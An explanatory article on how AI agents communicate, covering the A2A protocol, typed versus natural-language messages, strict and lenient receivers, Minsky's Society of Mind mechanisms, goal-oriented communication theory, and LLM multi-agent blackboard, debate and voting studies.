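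The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes two other gaps, which the data company Eon found when it moved three specialist agents behind A2A. The protocol did not carry the identity of the person who asked a question, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Despite these gaps, Eon would choose A2A again.

It is unclear how widely developers use A2A. The project reports support from over 150 organizations and use in supply chains and finance. *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (Dougherty, 2026) recommends the protocol but says that its usage remains low and that advanced teams of agents still run on a single machine. Both accounts can be true, because a company can support a protocol that few of its customers use. A builder whose agents all run on one machine has little need for published cards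 but could still borrow A2A's list of task states.

### One message in three forms

The purchasing agent could also send its request as a typed record:

```
{
  "type": "request",
  "order_id": "PO-4471",
  "reaches_customer_by": "2026-12-11T23:59:59+00:00"
}
```

Or the agent could write a more careful English sentence: "Please send order PO-4471 so that it reaches the customer by the end of Friday 11 December 2026, London time."

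| Version | Type of message | Which order | Sent or delivered | Time zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send the large order by Friday" | Unlabelled | Open | Open | Open |
| KQML | Fixed | Depends on the ontology | Depends on the ontology | Depends on the ontology |
| Typed record | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Careful English | Unlabelled, but clear | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The careful sentence is as precise as the record because both give the order number, name the event and specify the clock. But a program can check the record and, if the order number is missing, reject it before any agent acts on it. A program can't easily tell a careful sentence from a careless one, and an agent may not write carefully every time.

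The record can't hold details it has no field for, such as that the customer will accept half the order on Friday and the rest on Monday. The agent may leave such a detail out or put it in the wrong field. A sensible compromise is to use fields for whatever would cause serious problems if misread and a free-text note for everything else. A2A allows both in one message. The builder should also decide which one counts if they conflict, because an agent might put Friday in the field and Monday in the note.

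### Learned codes and internal states

Agents can also learn a code by trial and error. A program rewards a sender and a receiver when they complete a task, and they gradually attach meanings to symbols that had none. For the original warehouse message, such a pair could use eight symbols, one for each combination of order, event and time zone. Each message would take only three bits and specify all three details.

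Only the agents that invent a code know it. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur et al., 2017) reports that most of the codes its agents invented were highly effective, but people could not interpret them. Such a code is also likely to fail with a new partner, as the private conventions of the Hanabi agents did. It may also have no symbol for a situation that never came up in training.

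Language models can exchange far more information if, instead of words, they send the long lists of numbers that represent tokens internally. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that may be useless to another model, but it can include alternatives and uncertainty that the chosen token leaves out.

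Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to convert one model's stored internal state into a form a second model could use. The second model was about 3% to 5% more accurate than when the two exchanged text, and the exchange took about half the time. However, this method requires access to the internals of both models and a converter trained for them. A2A is designed to keep each agent's internals hidden, so it rules this method out.

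If agents exchange internal states instead of text, someone investigating a mistake would find only numbers in the log. The agents could produce a summary in English, but nobody could easily confirm that it matched what they had exchanged. Internal states therefore suit steps that one builder controls and whose output a program can test, such as when two models work on the same piece of code. An order that commits a company to spend money should be in a form people can read.

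### Strict and lenient receivers

Whichever language the builder chooses, some messages will break its rules. For example, a record might arrive with the deadline "2026-12-11T23:59:59" and no time zone. A strict receiver rejects the record, while a lenient one assumes a time zone and accepts it.

Jon Postel, who edited many early internet standards, favoured lenient receivers. His principle, from a 1980 specification of the internet protocol TCP, was to be conservative in what you send and to "be liberal in what you accept". This makes sense when many organizations write software from an incomplete specification. A receiver that accepts messages with small mistakes can work with more partners, and a user doesn't lose a message because of a stray character.

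RFC 9413 (2023), an internet standards document by Martin Thomson and David Schinazi, argues that leniency lets faults accumulate. If the receiver silently repairs the deadline, the sender never learns of its mistake. Other developers copy the faulty format because it works, and new receivers have to accept it too. The mistake eventually becomes part of the protocol, although no specification describes it. Receivers may also repair the deadline differently. One in Singapore might assume local time instead of London time. Thomson and Schinazi want people to keep maintaining a protocol after its release, correct the specification where it is unclear, and let faulty messages fail so that their senders fix them.

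Ghumare reports that A2A servers on version 0.3 tolerated quick replies from an agent in the middle of a task's updates, but version 1.0 treats them as errors. This change is the most common reason that working agents break when developers upgrade them.

*The A2A CLI turns any script into an agent* (2026) describes how the operator of APIs.io, a catalogue of online services, tried A2A's new official client on the catalogue's own agent card. The client rejected the card with the error "expected exactly one OAuth flow, got 2". OAuth is a login standard. The card was written for version 0.3 and listed two login methods, but the client allowed only one. The check was useful because it revealed a fault in a card that the catalogue had been counting as present. The error message identified the fault exactly and the fix was small, but the client could not use the card until someone fixed it.

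A strict check can reject correct cards if its rules are wrong. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* reports that only 258 of the 421 providers in the same catalogue had cards that passed the catalogue's structural checks. But those checks count a field named `supportedInterfaces` as a mistake, while Ghumare says version 1.0 introduced it. The checks have probably failed some correct cards, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how many are faulty.

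Builders can reduce the problems that strictness causes by declaring versions. An A2A server can offer versions 0.3 and 1.0 side by side, and it treats a request without a version label as 0.3, so the receiver follows a published rule instead of guessing. A2A and MCP also set public limits on their leniency. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* keeps the old name of a field available, marked as outdated, until the next major release, and MCP gives developers at least twelve months before it removes a feature.

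Language-model agents are lenient by default. A model that receives a deadline without a time zone will usually pick a plausible one and continue without reporting an error, and it may pick a different one next time. The objection in RFC 9413 is therefore especially relevant to them. An ordinary program should check the fields before the model sees the message, and return faulty records with the reason. If rejecting a message would do more harm than a wrong guess, the receiver can repair the message, but it should record the repair and report it to the sender. These steps don't catch a correctly formatted record with the wrong order number.

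## Communicating without shared definitions: Minsky's proposals

Typed records and formal agent languages depend on someone defining their terms in advance. Marvin Minsky wanted to explain how the parts of a mind could work together without such definitions. In *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (1977), he asked how the simplicity of agents affects communication between parts of one mind. His proposals, most of which appear in *The Society of Mind*, let one agent usefully affect another even though they share no definitions.

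### Why simple agents cannot share a dictionary

One of Minsky's examples is Builder, a group of agents that stacks children's blocks. One of its agents, Add, activates two others, Get and Put. Neither has to interpret Add's signal, because its connections already determine what it does when the signal arrives. In section 6.12 of the book, *Internal Communication*, Minsky argues that it makes sense to talk about meaning only in a system large enough to have many meanings.

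Translating between two small agents is therefore harder than translating between human languages. A human word has many meanings, and a translator narrows them down to one that both languages can express. Small agents have too few meanings for this to work. Suppose two agents each do things chosen at random from 10,000 possibilities. If each does 1,000, they share about 100. If each does five, the chance that they share even one is about 1 in 400. The abilities of agents in a mind are not chosen at random, but a dictionary between Get and an agent that recognizes colours would still have almost no entries.

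Minsky argues that people communicate less than they think, so they are less of an exception than they seem. They do talk to each other despite having very different thoughts and purposes, and a speaker can often use examples to lead the listener to a structure they both already have, but neither can describe how that structure works. For example, people can talk about riding a bicycle but can't explain how they balance on one, because the part of the mind that handles language has no access to the parts that do the balancing.

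Most agencies (groups of agents that do a job together) therefore have to use each other without understanding each other. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* calls this exploitation and describes it as the most common relationship among agencies. In *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research, Minsky (1988) adds that a mind needs managers to prevent conflicts over limited resources. The details of their subordinates' work would overwhelm these managers, so they work from summaries the subordinates prepare.

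### K-lines

A K-line, short for knowledge-line, is an agent that turns on a particular set of other agents. When a person solves a problem, a new K-line attaches to the agents that are active at the time. Activating the K-line later turns those agents on again. Minsky (1979), in *K-Lines*, calls the result a partial mental state because it involves only some of the mind's agencies. This partly restores the state the person was in when they solved the earlier problem, which should help with similar ones.

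*8.1 K-Lines* illustrates this with an idea from Kenneth Haase, an MIT student. Before repairing a bicycle, you smear your hands with red paint, so every tool you use gets marked. Next time, you start by taking out the red-marked tools. If you use a different colour for each kind of job, some tools will have several colours, just as one agent can belong to many K-lines.

The paint works without describing the tools or being interpreted by them. Similarly, an agent can activate a K-line without knowing how the agents at the other end represent anything. Singh explains that the K-lines between them store that information from earlier successes.

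One signal can have a different effect on each agency that receives it. In *19.5 Polynemes*, the agent for the word "apple" puts the colour agency into its state for red, the shape agency into its state for round and the size agency into its state for apple-sized. Each agency has learned its own response, so each has a private dictionary and needs no information about what "apple" means to the others.

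A K-line's memories don't have to fit a new situation exactly. *8.5 Level-Bands* explains that a K-line connects only weakly to some details, which serve as default assumptions. Someone who remembers a typical kite as red will think of red when hearing about Jack's kite, but if they learn that the kite is green, stronger signals from the green-colour agents suppress the remembered red.

K-lines have two weaknesses. First, they record agents that didn't help along with those that did, just as the paint also marks a wrench that you tried and found didn't fit. Minsky says only that efficient K-lines would need cleverer policies. Second, a K-line can only reactivate agents that were active together before. It can prepare a mind for a familiar kind of job, but it can't by itself convey a new arrangement of familiar parts, such as which of two people gave the other a kite.

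### Connection lines

If every agent needed its own wire to every other agent, 1,000 agents would need almost a million wires. *20.8 Connection Lines* describes a scheme that Calvin Mooers invented in 1946, in which all the agents share a small set of wires. Each sender activates its own random combination of wires, and each receiver responds when all the wires in its target combination are active.

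Minsky's small example has ten wires, and each signal uses five of them. There are 252 ways to choose five wires out of ten, so the wires can carry 252 different signals, but only one at a time. If all 252 combinations are in use and two senders act at once, they will also arouse an average of about 43 of the other 250 receivers.

More wires solve this problem. The chance of a false signal is easy to estimate. Suppose there are n wires, each symbol uses k of them, and m symbols are active at once. A given symbol leaves a given wire idle with probability 1 − k/n, so all m symbols leave it idle with probability (1 − k/n)ᵐ. The wire is therefore active with probability 1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ. A symbol that nobody sent seems to be present if all k of its wires happen to be active, which has a probability of about

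(1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ)ᵏ.

The table shows the results for 100 wires with five per symbol. The last column gives the average number of false symbols if the agents use a vocabulary of 1,000.

| Active symbols | Wires active | Chance that a given absent symbol seems present | False symbols in a vocabulary of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 1 in 17,000 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 23% | 1 in 1,700 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 10 |
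| 20 | 64% | 11% | 106 |

The formula assumes the wires are independent, so it overstates the risk when few symbols are active. An exact count puts the risk at about 1 in 32,000 for three active symbols and 0.9% for ten.

Errors rise gradually because each extra symbol activates only a few more wires, and a false signal appears only when every wire in another symbol's combination is active. A compact code would fail much sooner. Seven wires are enough to give each of 128 symbols its own pattern of on and off, but if two agents send at once, their patterns merge and may form the pattern of a third symbol. Giving each symbol its own wire would prevent false signals, but 100 wires could then carry only 100 symbols, compared with more than 75 million when each symbol uses a combination of five.

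The best number of wires per symbol depends on how many symbols are active at once. Using ten wires per symbol instead of five lowers the chance of a false signal to about 1 in 470,000 when three symbols are active, but raises it to 27% when 20 are active. In Minsky's larger example, 100 agents send at once over 10,000 wires, each using about 50. He puts the chance of wrongly activating any particular receiver at less than one in a trillion. The formula gives about 6 × 10⁻²¹, so his estimate is cautious.

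This scheme never misses a symbol as long as the wires work, but a receiver that requires all five of its wires will miss its symbol if one breaks. A receiver could instead accept any four, but with three active symbols, its chance of a false signal would rise from 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 550.

Errors on the wires increase gradually, but they can still make the society fail suddenly. With a vocabulary of 1,000 symbols, ten of them active, about 20 receivers respond, half of them by mistake. If each then sends a symbol of its own, there are 20 active symbols, and over 100 more receivers respond by mistake. Minsky calls this an avalanche. A designer therefore has to limit how many agents can send at once, or how readily they pass signals on.

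Minsky had reservations about random connection, which Singh presents as the method Minsky's agents use. In *20.9 Distributed Memory*, Minsky grants that random wiring produces few accidental interactions but calls it "a bad idea". If no wire means anything by itself, a sending agency has trouble learning how to use a receiving agency's abilities. Minsky expected small groups of wires to acquire a local significance, so that an agent could learn what a group did by watching what happened when the group was active. He left open how the agents would learn this. Several scientists had tried to build learning machines on a similar plan in the 1950s, without much success, but he hoped newer kinds of network would do better.

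### Re-duplication

K-lines and connection lines can arouse ideas, but a message such as "Mary flew from Boston" also has to show how the ideas fit together. *22.10 Verbal Expression* proposes that a speaker conveys a structure by building a copy of it and putting each step into words. The listener follows the steps using his or her own materials. Suppose Mary wants to tell Jack about a journey:

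1. Mary has a structure p in her mind, which represents the journey. She starts to build a second version, q.
2. She compares the two and notices that p has an origin (a starting point) but q does not.
3. She adds an origin to q and says "from".
4. She sees that the origin in p is Boston, adds that to q and says "Boston".
5. Jack has learned to respond to "from" by adding an origin to the structure he is building, and to "Boston" by arousing whatever he knows about the city.
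6. Mary continues until she notices no important difference between p and q.

If the origin is complicated, such as a town Jack has never heard of, Mary interrupts herself to build that part first, using words like "which" or "who". Minsky calls the operations behind these words grammar-tactics. Singh reports that Minsky later proposed a similar method for agencies inside one mind, in which the receiving agency rebuilds the idea in a different kind of representation.

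Jack's idea of Boston doesn't have to match Mary's. He might think of the harbour and she of her sister's flat, but both know where the journey began. Even if Jack knows nothing about Boston, he can still record that it was the starting point. Re-duplication can therefore convey new combinations of ideas, which a single K-line cannot.

But Mary compares p only with q, and both are in her own mind. She stops when her own copy is good enough, even if Jack has built something else. To discover a misunderstanding, she needs evidence of what he has built, such as a question from him or a mistake in what he does next.

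### Paranomes

Sometimes agents need no message because a change in one agent's representation automatically changes another's. In *29.2 Several Thoughts at Once*, Minsky uses the sentence "Mary gives Jack the kite", which can describe either a movement through space or a change of ownership. The two don't always occur together, since Mary can give Jack something without moving it.

*29.3 Paranomes* suggests that the mind represents both events at once, in separate structures with matching parts. The kite starts in Mary's hand in the physical structure and among her possessions in the ownership structure. A paranome is an agent that controls the matching parts together. When it turns on the starting point, the physical agency attends to Mary's hand and the ownership agency attends to what she owns. Each agency then applies its own methods to the same event without translating the other's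 description.

Singh thinks this may be the most common form of communication in Minsky's theory. He gives the example of two descriptions of a place, one relative to a person's body and the other from an outside point of view. If a paranome links them, a change to either produces the corresponding change in the other.

The links can also mislead when the two descriptions stop corresponding. If Mary lends Jack the kite, it moves to his hand but she still owns it. *29.4 Cross-Realm Correspondences* points out that "Jack's kite" can mean either the kite he is holding or a different one that he owns. Which meaning comes to mind depends on whether the listener has been thinking about where things are or who owns them. Links that keep two representations matched are therefore useful only if they also allow for cases in which the two should differ.

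### Why Minsky thought that thoughts are ambiguous

With all four mechanisms, the receiver can end up with something different from what the sender had. Minsky wrote in *20.1 Ambiguity*, "Thoughts themselves are ambiguous!" He thought the sender has no exact meaning to convey, so better engineering could not remove this difference.

Minsky considers two meanings of "what you're thinking now." If it means the state of every agency in your mind, you can't express most of it, because the agency that handles language has no access to it. If it means only the state of some higher-level agencies, you have to anticipate what other agencies are about to do in order to express it, because what an agency's state signifies depends on how it is likely to affect them. Finding the words also changes your state of mind, so the thought you express is not the one you started with.

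Not all the claims in this argument imply ambiguity. A thought can be hard to put into words, or can change quickly, and still be definite while it lasts. The strongest claim is that a thought may leave open a distinction that matters later. When the purchasing agent asks the warehouse agent to send the large order by Friday, it may never have considered whether the order should leave the building or reach the customer by then. In that case, better wording could not settle which one it meant, because it had not decided.

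The argument is much weaker for simple references. If both agents use the same numbering, an order number such as PO-4471 identifies one order, whatever else the agent has in mind. Minsky's claim therefore gives designers little reason to leave numbers, dates and names vague. It applies mainly to plans and goals, where the sender can't foresee every choice the receiver will face.

### How context selects a reading

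People usually understand ambiguous sentences without effort. In "I wrote a note to my sister", "note" could mean a short letter, a banknote or a musical sound, but few listeners would notice the ambiguity. Minsky argues that this is because people are already good at coping with ambiguous thoughts, and the same process deals with ambiguous words.

*20.2 Negotiating Ambiguity* explains the process using the sentence "John shot two bucks". A buck can be a male deer or a dollar, and in American slang, to shoot can mean to bet. Each word has two meanings, so the sentence has four possible readings. People rarely shoot at dollars or bet deer, which leaves the hunting and gambling readings.

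If the conversation has been about the outdoors, the agents for "deer" and "gun" start with a small advantage. They arouse related agents, such as those for forests and animals, which in turn support them. Minsky calls this ring-closing. "Deer" also competes with "dollar", and "gun" with "bet", in what Minsky calls cross-exclusion groups, where each option suppresses its rivals. As "deer" and "gun" grow stronger, they weaken "dollar" and "bet", which then give each other less support. After a few rounds, only the hunting interpretation remains.

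Minsky gives no equations, but a simple version with made-up numbers shows how quickly this could happen. "Deer" starts at 52% and "dollar" at 48%, with "gun" and "bet" at 50% each. Each round multiplies the percentage for each meaning by the percentage for the meaning that supports it, then rescales the results so that the two meanings of each word add up to 100%. "Deer" rises from 52% to 54% in the second round, 65% in the fourth, 93% in the sixth and 99% in the seventh. If "deer" had started at 48% and "dollar" at 52%, "dollar" would have reached 99% in the seventh round instead.

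The final certainty is misleading because the only evidence was a small initial bias, which the process recounted in every round. A society that keeps only the winning reading cannot tell a well-supported choice from a nearly random one. An agent that may need to reconsider should therefore also record how close the alternatives were at the start.

People also sometimes consider an implausible reading before context rules it out. With "I drink port", though, they take "port" to mean wine and never think of harbours. *Dimensions of Ambiguity* considers a rule that would explain this: listeners ignore any meaning that doesn't fit the verb if another meaning does. "The astronomer married a star" is evidence against the rule, because many people briefly think of a star in the sky. Minsky uses nearly the same sentence. He suggests that "astronomer" favours the celestial meaning at first, and that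 it then loses because people don't marry celestial objects. The momentary confusion fits his account of competing meanings better than it fits the rule.

Ring-closing can also fill in what a message leaves out. In *19.10 Closing the Ring*, three of an apple's five listed properties are enough to arouse the idea of an apple, which then brings back the other two. But the speaker may have meant a tomato or a pomegranate. Minsky accepts that such guesses will often be wrong, and thinks a memory can be powerful only if it is allowed to make mistakes. Those mistakes are tolerable when recognizing fruit, but much less so when deciding which order to ship.

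### What the mechanisms still require

None of Minsky's mechanisms works without preparation. Each replaces a shared dictionary with something else that the agents must have in common.

| Mechanism | What it needs first | Who or what provides it |
|---|---|---|
| K-lines | Earlier occasions when the same agents worked together successfully | Experience |
| Connection lines | Wires whose use stays stable long enough for agents to learn it | The designer, then experience |
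| Re-duplication | Matching steps for building and rebuilding a structure | A common language or joint training |
| Paranomes | Fixed links between corresponding parts of different representations | Evolution or the designer |

Re-duplication comes closest to requiring a shared dictionary. Singh notes that it works only if both agents agree well enough on what the words for the building steps mean. If Jack takes "from" to introduce the destination, he will build the journey backwards. Someone still has to establish this agreement, but it can cover far fewer words than a full dictionary, since a few dozen building steps can produce an unlimited number of structures.

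Paranomes also depend on prior agreement, though less obviously. Minsky's glossary entry classes them among agents whose effects depend more on genetic design than on learning. Evolution could have linked the corresponding parts in a brain, but in a computer program someone has to decide that "origin" in one representation corresponds to "previous owner" in another, which is the same kind of work as writing a shared definition.

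It is also hard to say how well the mechanisms would work together. Singh reported in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of the theory, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments scattered through the book and at different levels of detail. By contrast, researchers had produced a series of working versions of Soar, a theory in which Allen Newell tried to explain the mind with a small set of basic mechanisms.

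Some parts of Minsky's proposals were implemented in working programs. Robert Hearn built a system that used several of them to control a simulated robot. K-lines led directly to derivational analogy, a method in which a program stores the whole search that led to a solution, including the dead ends, and replays it on a similar problem. This partly addresses the problem of the wrench that didn't fit, because the program has a record of what failed. Singh compares ring-closing with Judea Pearl's belief propagation, a successful method for combining evidence in a network of probabilities. However, Minsky never interpreted his agents' activity in terms of probability, so his version doesn't measure how confident an agent should be in a reading.

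The theory is too loosely specified for these successes to confirm it. Minsky doesn't say exactly which agents a K-line should attach to, how a receiver learns its wires or how many clues are enough, so two programmers could follow the book faithfully and build systems that behave very differently. In his 1988 report, he expected large reasoning systems to need relatively few connections but admitted that he had no formal theory of when they would.

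### A proof about communication without a common language

Computer scientists later proved that two parties can sometimes succeed without a common language. Juba and Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, proposed that this is possible when the parties' goals are compatible and each can check whether it is achieving its own. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, turned this idea into a general theory. They judge communication by whether it achieves a goal, so a misunderstanding matters only if it affects that goal.

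Their basic model has a user with a goal and a server that can help achieve it. For example, a computer might need to print a document without knowing which format the printer accepts. An imaginary referee watches and decides whether the user is achieving the goal. The user knows only that the server belongs to some class of possible servers. Each server in the class is helpful, meaning that at least one strategy would let a user achieve the goal with it.

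The user also needs a way to tell whether it is making progress, which Goldreich and colleagues call sensing. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Safety.** If the user is failing at the goal, it keeps receiving negative signals.
- **Viability.** With at least one suitable strategy, the negative signals eventually stop.

Neither condition is enough alone. A signal that is always negative is safe but rejects even a strategy that works, while one that is always positive is viable but never detects a failure.

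Given suitable sensing, the user can list every possible strategy and try them in order, moving to the next whenever it receives a negative signal after a reasonable settling-in period. Suppose the 40th strategy would work. Each earlier strategy either works or eventually produces a negative signal, so the user either succeeds sooner or reaches the 40th and stays with it. The user doesn't have to understand the server's language beyond finding a strategy that works. Goldreich and colleagues explain on the paper's web page that if two parties could achieve their goals with an adequate interpreter, they can also do so without one, although they may make mistakes at first.

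#### Why feedback is essential

Goldreich and colleagues use an example with two printers to show why feedback matters. In each round, the user has to get a 0 or a 1 printed. One printer prints whatever the user sends, and the other prints the opposite. If the user can't see the result, no strategy works with both printers, because whatever it sends, one of them prints the wrong digit. If the user learns whether the last digit was correct, it can start by sending the digit unchanged and switch to sending the opposite after a failure.

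The feedback must show whether the goal was met. If the warehouse agent reports "completed" whenever it ships something, the signal is unsafe, because the purchasing agent will receive it even when the wrong order has gone out. A customer's confirmation that the right goods arrived would be much better. Re-duplication lacks this kind of feedback, since Mary checks her own copy and not what Jack does.

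Some goals are too hard to check. In their earlier work, Juba and Sudan considered a weak computer that asks a powerful one to solve a problem. They proved that the weak computer can overcome a misunderstanding if and only if the problem belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The later theory covers many other goals, and the server can be less powerful than the user if it has something the user lacks, such as access to a printer.

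Goldreich and colleagues prove that sensing is necessary as well as sufficient when the user has to achieve a goal once and then stop. Sensing is not strictly necessary in an endless series of tasks, because a user may be succeeding without knowing it.

#### What it costs

Trying every strategy can take a very long time. Suppose a warehouse agent reads orders according to one of eight conventions. A purchasing agent that doesn't know which one may have to try seven wrong ones first. With 20 details that each have two possible interpretations, there are more than a million combinations (2²⁰). Goldreich and colleagues prove that in general no method can do better than this kind of search. They present their solution as proof that success is possible and do not recommend using it in practice.

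More detailed feedback can greatly reduce the number of failed attempts. If the purchasing agent learns which of the 20 details were wrong, and not just that the attempt failed, it can correct all of them after one mistake. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022), a survey of the field, reports a claim that building a universal strategy from sensing is equivalent to designing an online learning algorithm, a program that improves as results come in. Such a program can be efficient when one mistake rules out many possibilities.

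The search is also shorter when the parties are similar. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) argued that people could talk to aliens who wanted to cooperate, because all problem-solvers face the same limits on space, time and materials and would therefore think in similar ways. He described his arguments for this as very weak. Goldreich and colleagues don't need to assume this similarity, but without it they have to allow for every possible strategy. Two agents trained on much the same text can start with the few readings that people commonly use, and they need feedback mainly to choose among those.

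The proof also doesn't account for some of the damage that mistakes can do. It counts an endless series of tasks as a success if the user fails only a finite number of times, however large. It also assumes that the right strategy will still work after those failures. Goldreich and colleagues show that it helps if the user can reset the server, or can test a strategy on small cases before using it on real ones. The purchasing agent could, for instance, ask for a list of the items the warehouse agent is about to ship, because it can correct only later orders once the customer has received the wrong goods.

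## Applying Minsky's proposals to language-model agents

Minsky's agents were tiny and had no common language, whereas language-model agents can attempt almost any task and can all read and write English. They therefore don't have the problem that led Minsky to look for substitutes for a dictionary. Two language models share nearly all their words, and one can explain an unfamiliar term to the other in a sentence. Singh warned readers not to picture a society of mind as a human community, since people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents were specialists, but today's teams of language-model agents are closer to a human community.

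Two of Minsky's problems remain. First, each agent has context that the others lack. If the purchasing agent has read that the customer's office closes at noon on Friday, it will take "by Friday" to mean by noon, but the warehouse agent may not. Second, agents can use the same word differently. A coding agent may call a feature finished when it has written the code, while a testing agent may call it finished only when the tests pass. A common language can hide this problem, because agents that use the same word may wrongly assume they mean the same thing by it.

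### Shared workspaces

Paranomes make messages unnecessary by changing the matching parts of several representations together. The nearest working counterpart is a shared workspace, meaning a file, board or database that several agents read and change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as examples shared documents, code repositories, task queues and notes attached to other agents' work. Coordinating through traces left in a shared medium is called stigmergy, a term from research on how termites build nests.

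The match is only partial, because in a workspace the second agent has to look for the change and interpret it correctly. An order database would be a closer match if changing a delivery date also recalculated the warehouse's packing schedule and the buyer's cash forecast. Each agent would then see the change in its own format, but someone would have to program the links.

Agents will use a shared workspace even if nobody tells them to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes a test with four agents, two of which each held half of a computation. The agents had a place to store data, but their instructions didn't mention collaboration or that the others could use the same store. In tests on nine models, agents could coordinate through it.

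The best-known kind of workspace is the blackboard, a design from the 1980s in which programs with different expertise post partial results on a common board. Singh reported in 2003 that nobody had built one with hundreds of agents. Most agents could not understand each other's entries, and those that could often came into conflict. Agents built on language models can largely understand each other's entries, but conflict is still a problem.

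A blackboard is especially useful when agents hold different information. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025), a main agent posts a request for data without assigning it to anyone. Other agents, each responsible for some of the files, decide whether to respond. On three sets of data-science tasks, this design scored 13% to 57% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative. The alternatives included a team whose manager assigned the work. A likely advantage is that the main agent doesn't need to know which agent has which files.

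The gains are smaller on exam questions, where every agent has the same information. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes a team that communicated only through a board and drew its members at random from two models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The team averaged 81.7% on six sets of questions, compared with 80.6% for the next best team and 80.1% for one Qwen agent that reasoned step by step. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, a board used only by Qwen agents raised the score from 76.4% to 78.6%, but one used only by Llama agents lowered it from 62.2% to 58.4%.

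### Saved skills and restated tasks

The counterpart of a K-line is a saved skill, a file of instructions from an earlier job that an agent loads when it gets a similar one. The match is loose because a K-line activates other agents directly, while a language model has to read the file and may misread it. A saved context, such as the full record of an earlier session, is closer because it roughly restores the model's earlier state. But it brings back irrelevant details too, whereas a K-line holds details weakly enough for new facts to override them.

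Singh lists questions that anyone building K-lines has to answer, including how to find the right K-line, how to adapt it to a new problem and how to record successes and failures. The same questions apply to saved skills. For example, the agents in the AI Village wrote guides but did not direct newcomers to them.

An agent that restates a task in its own terms before starting does something close to re-duplication. If it sends the restatement back, the sender can compare it with the intended meaning, which is a check that Minsky's account lacked. This works only if the restatement is more specific than the original message. For example, "I'll hand PO-4471 to the carrier on Friday afternoon" shows which order and which event the warehouse agent has in mind, while "I'll send the large order by Friday" shows neither.

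### Supervisors and third views

Minsky divided part of the mind into an A-brain, which thinks about the outside world, and a B-brain, which watches the A-brain. The B-brain looks for faults that can occur in any kind of task, such as repeating the same steps without progress. A supervising agent closely matches the B-brain if it reads another agent's log and interrupts when that agent keeps repeating a failed command. Such faults are common in agent teams, which often repeat steps they have already completed.

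Han and Zhang's team includes a critic, which looks for errors in what the others write, and a cleaner, which removes useless or repeated messages from the board. The cleaner is closer to Minsky's B-brain, since neither an agent that checks answers nor a manager that assigns work is a B-brain. A supervisor doesn't have to be a language model, since an ordinary program can count repeated commands. Minsky also proposed suppressors, agents that block dangerous actions. A permission check that stops an agent from deleting a database does the same job.

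Under Minsky's principle of non-compromise, when two agents disagree, their manager should bring in a third agent instead of averaging their answers or giving one more weight. The third agent's different perspective may remove the conflict. Suppose the purchasing and warehouse agents disagree about whether "the large order" means the one with the highest value or the one with the most items. Averaging the two orders makes no sense, but a shipping agent may know that the carrier has already collected one of them, which leaves only the other to send.

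The conflict resolver in Han and Zhang's team only identifies the agents that contradict each other and has them talk in private. This departs from Minsky's principle because no agent brings a new perspective. If the two agents misread the same message in different ways, talking to each other may not reveal what the sender meant.

### Societies built on Minsky's ideas

Some early attempts to build on the theory used small specialists, as Minsky did. In *Reuse and arbitration in diverse Societies of Mind*, O'Leary used five agents, including a hunter, a lookout and a navigator, to control a simulated animal. Each agent could propose actions and specify how long it would wait, and a fixed ranking settled conflicts. The score was the number of times the animal mated. In a world with little food, the society averaged 4.18, compared with 8.17 for a design by Bryson, who favours modules under a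 central plan. O'Leary deliberately kept the agents and conflict rules simple, so a better society might have matched that score.

Another system, the Society of Agents, solved every Sudoku and Kakuro puzzle in its tests and never lost a game of tic-tac-toe. It used the same agents for different games, but a central system shared information among them. These games have unambiguous rules, so the results provide little evidence about whether agents can cope with ambiguity.

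Later societies replaced Minsky's tiny agents with large models. In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) built societies of up to 129 members that communicated mainly in ordinary language. They valued ordinary language because it let them add or replace a member without changing how the members communicated. They kept Minsky's idea of varied specialists but relied on a common language, which he had tried to do without.

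One of their societies answered questions about pictures. An organizer repeatedly questioned three models that could see the picture, then summarized their answers for a leader, which made the final choice. The society scored 67.4%, compared with 60.3% for the best single model, which was not a member, so the comparison doesn't show how much the members gained by working together. A "democratic" version, in which the members voted, did worse than this "monarchy". Zhuge and colleagues suspected that the picture models understood language too poorly to vote well.

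*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) also cited Minsky, but its agents were copies of one general model, ChatGPT. Three agents answered a question separately, read each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds. On arithmetic, debate scored 81.8%, a majority vote 69.0% and a single agent 67.0%.

One of their examples shows the danger of compromise. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent counted 225 gems and the other correctly counted 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent accepted the right number of rubies but kept part of its own mistake about the emeralds, and answered 560. It reached 595 only in the next round.

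### Debate and voting

When a debate gives a better result, the improvement may come from having several answers rather than from the discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by comparing debates among five agents with a simple vote on their first answers. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
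|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

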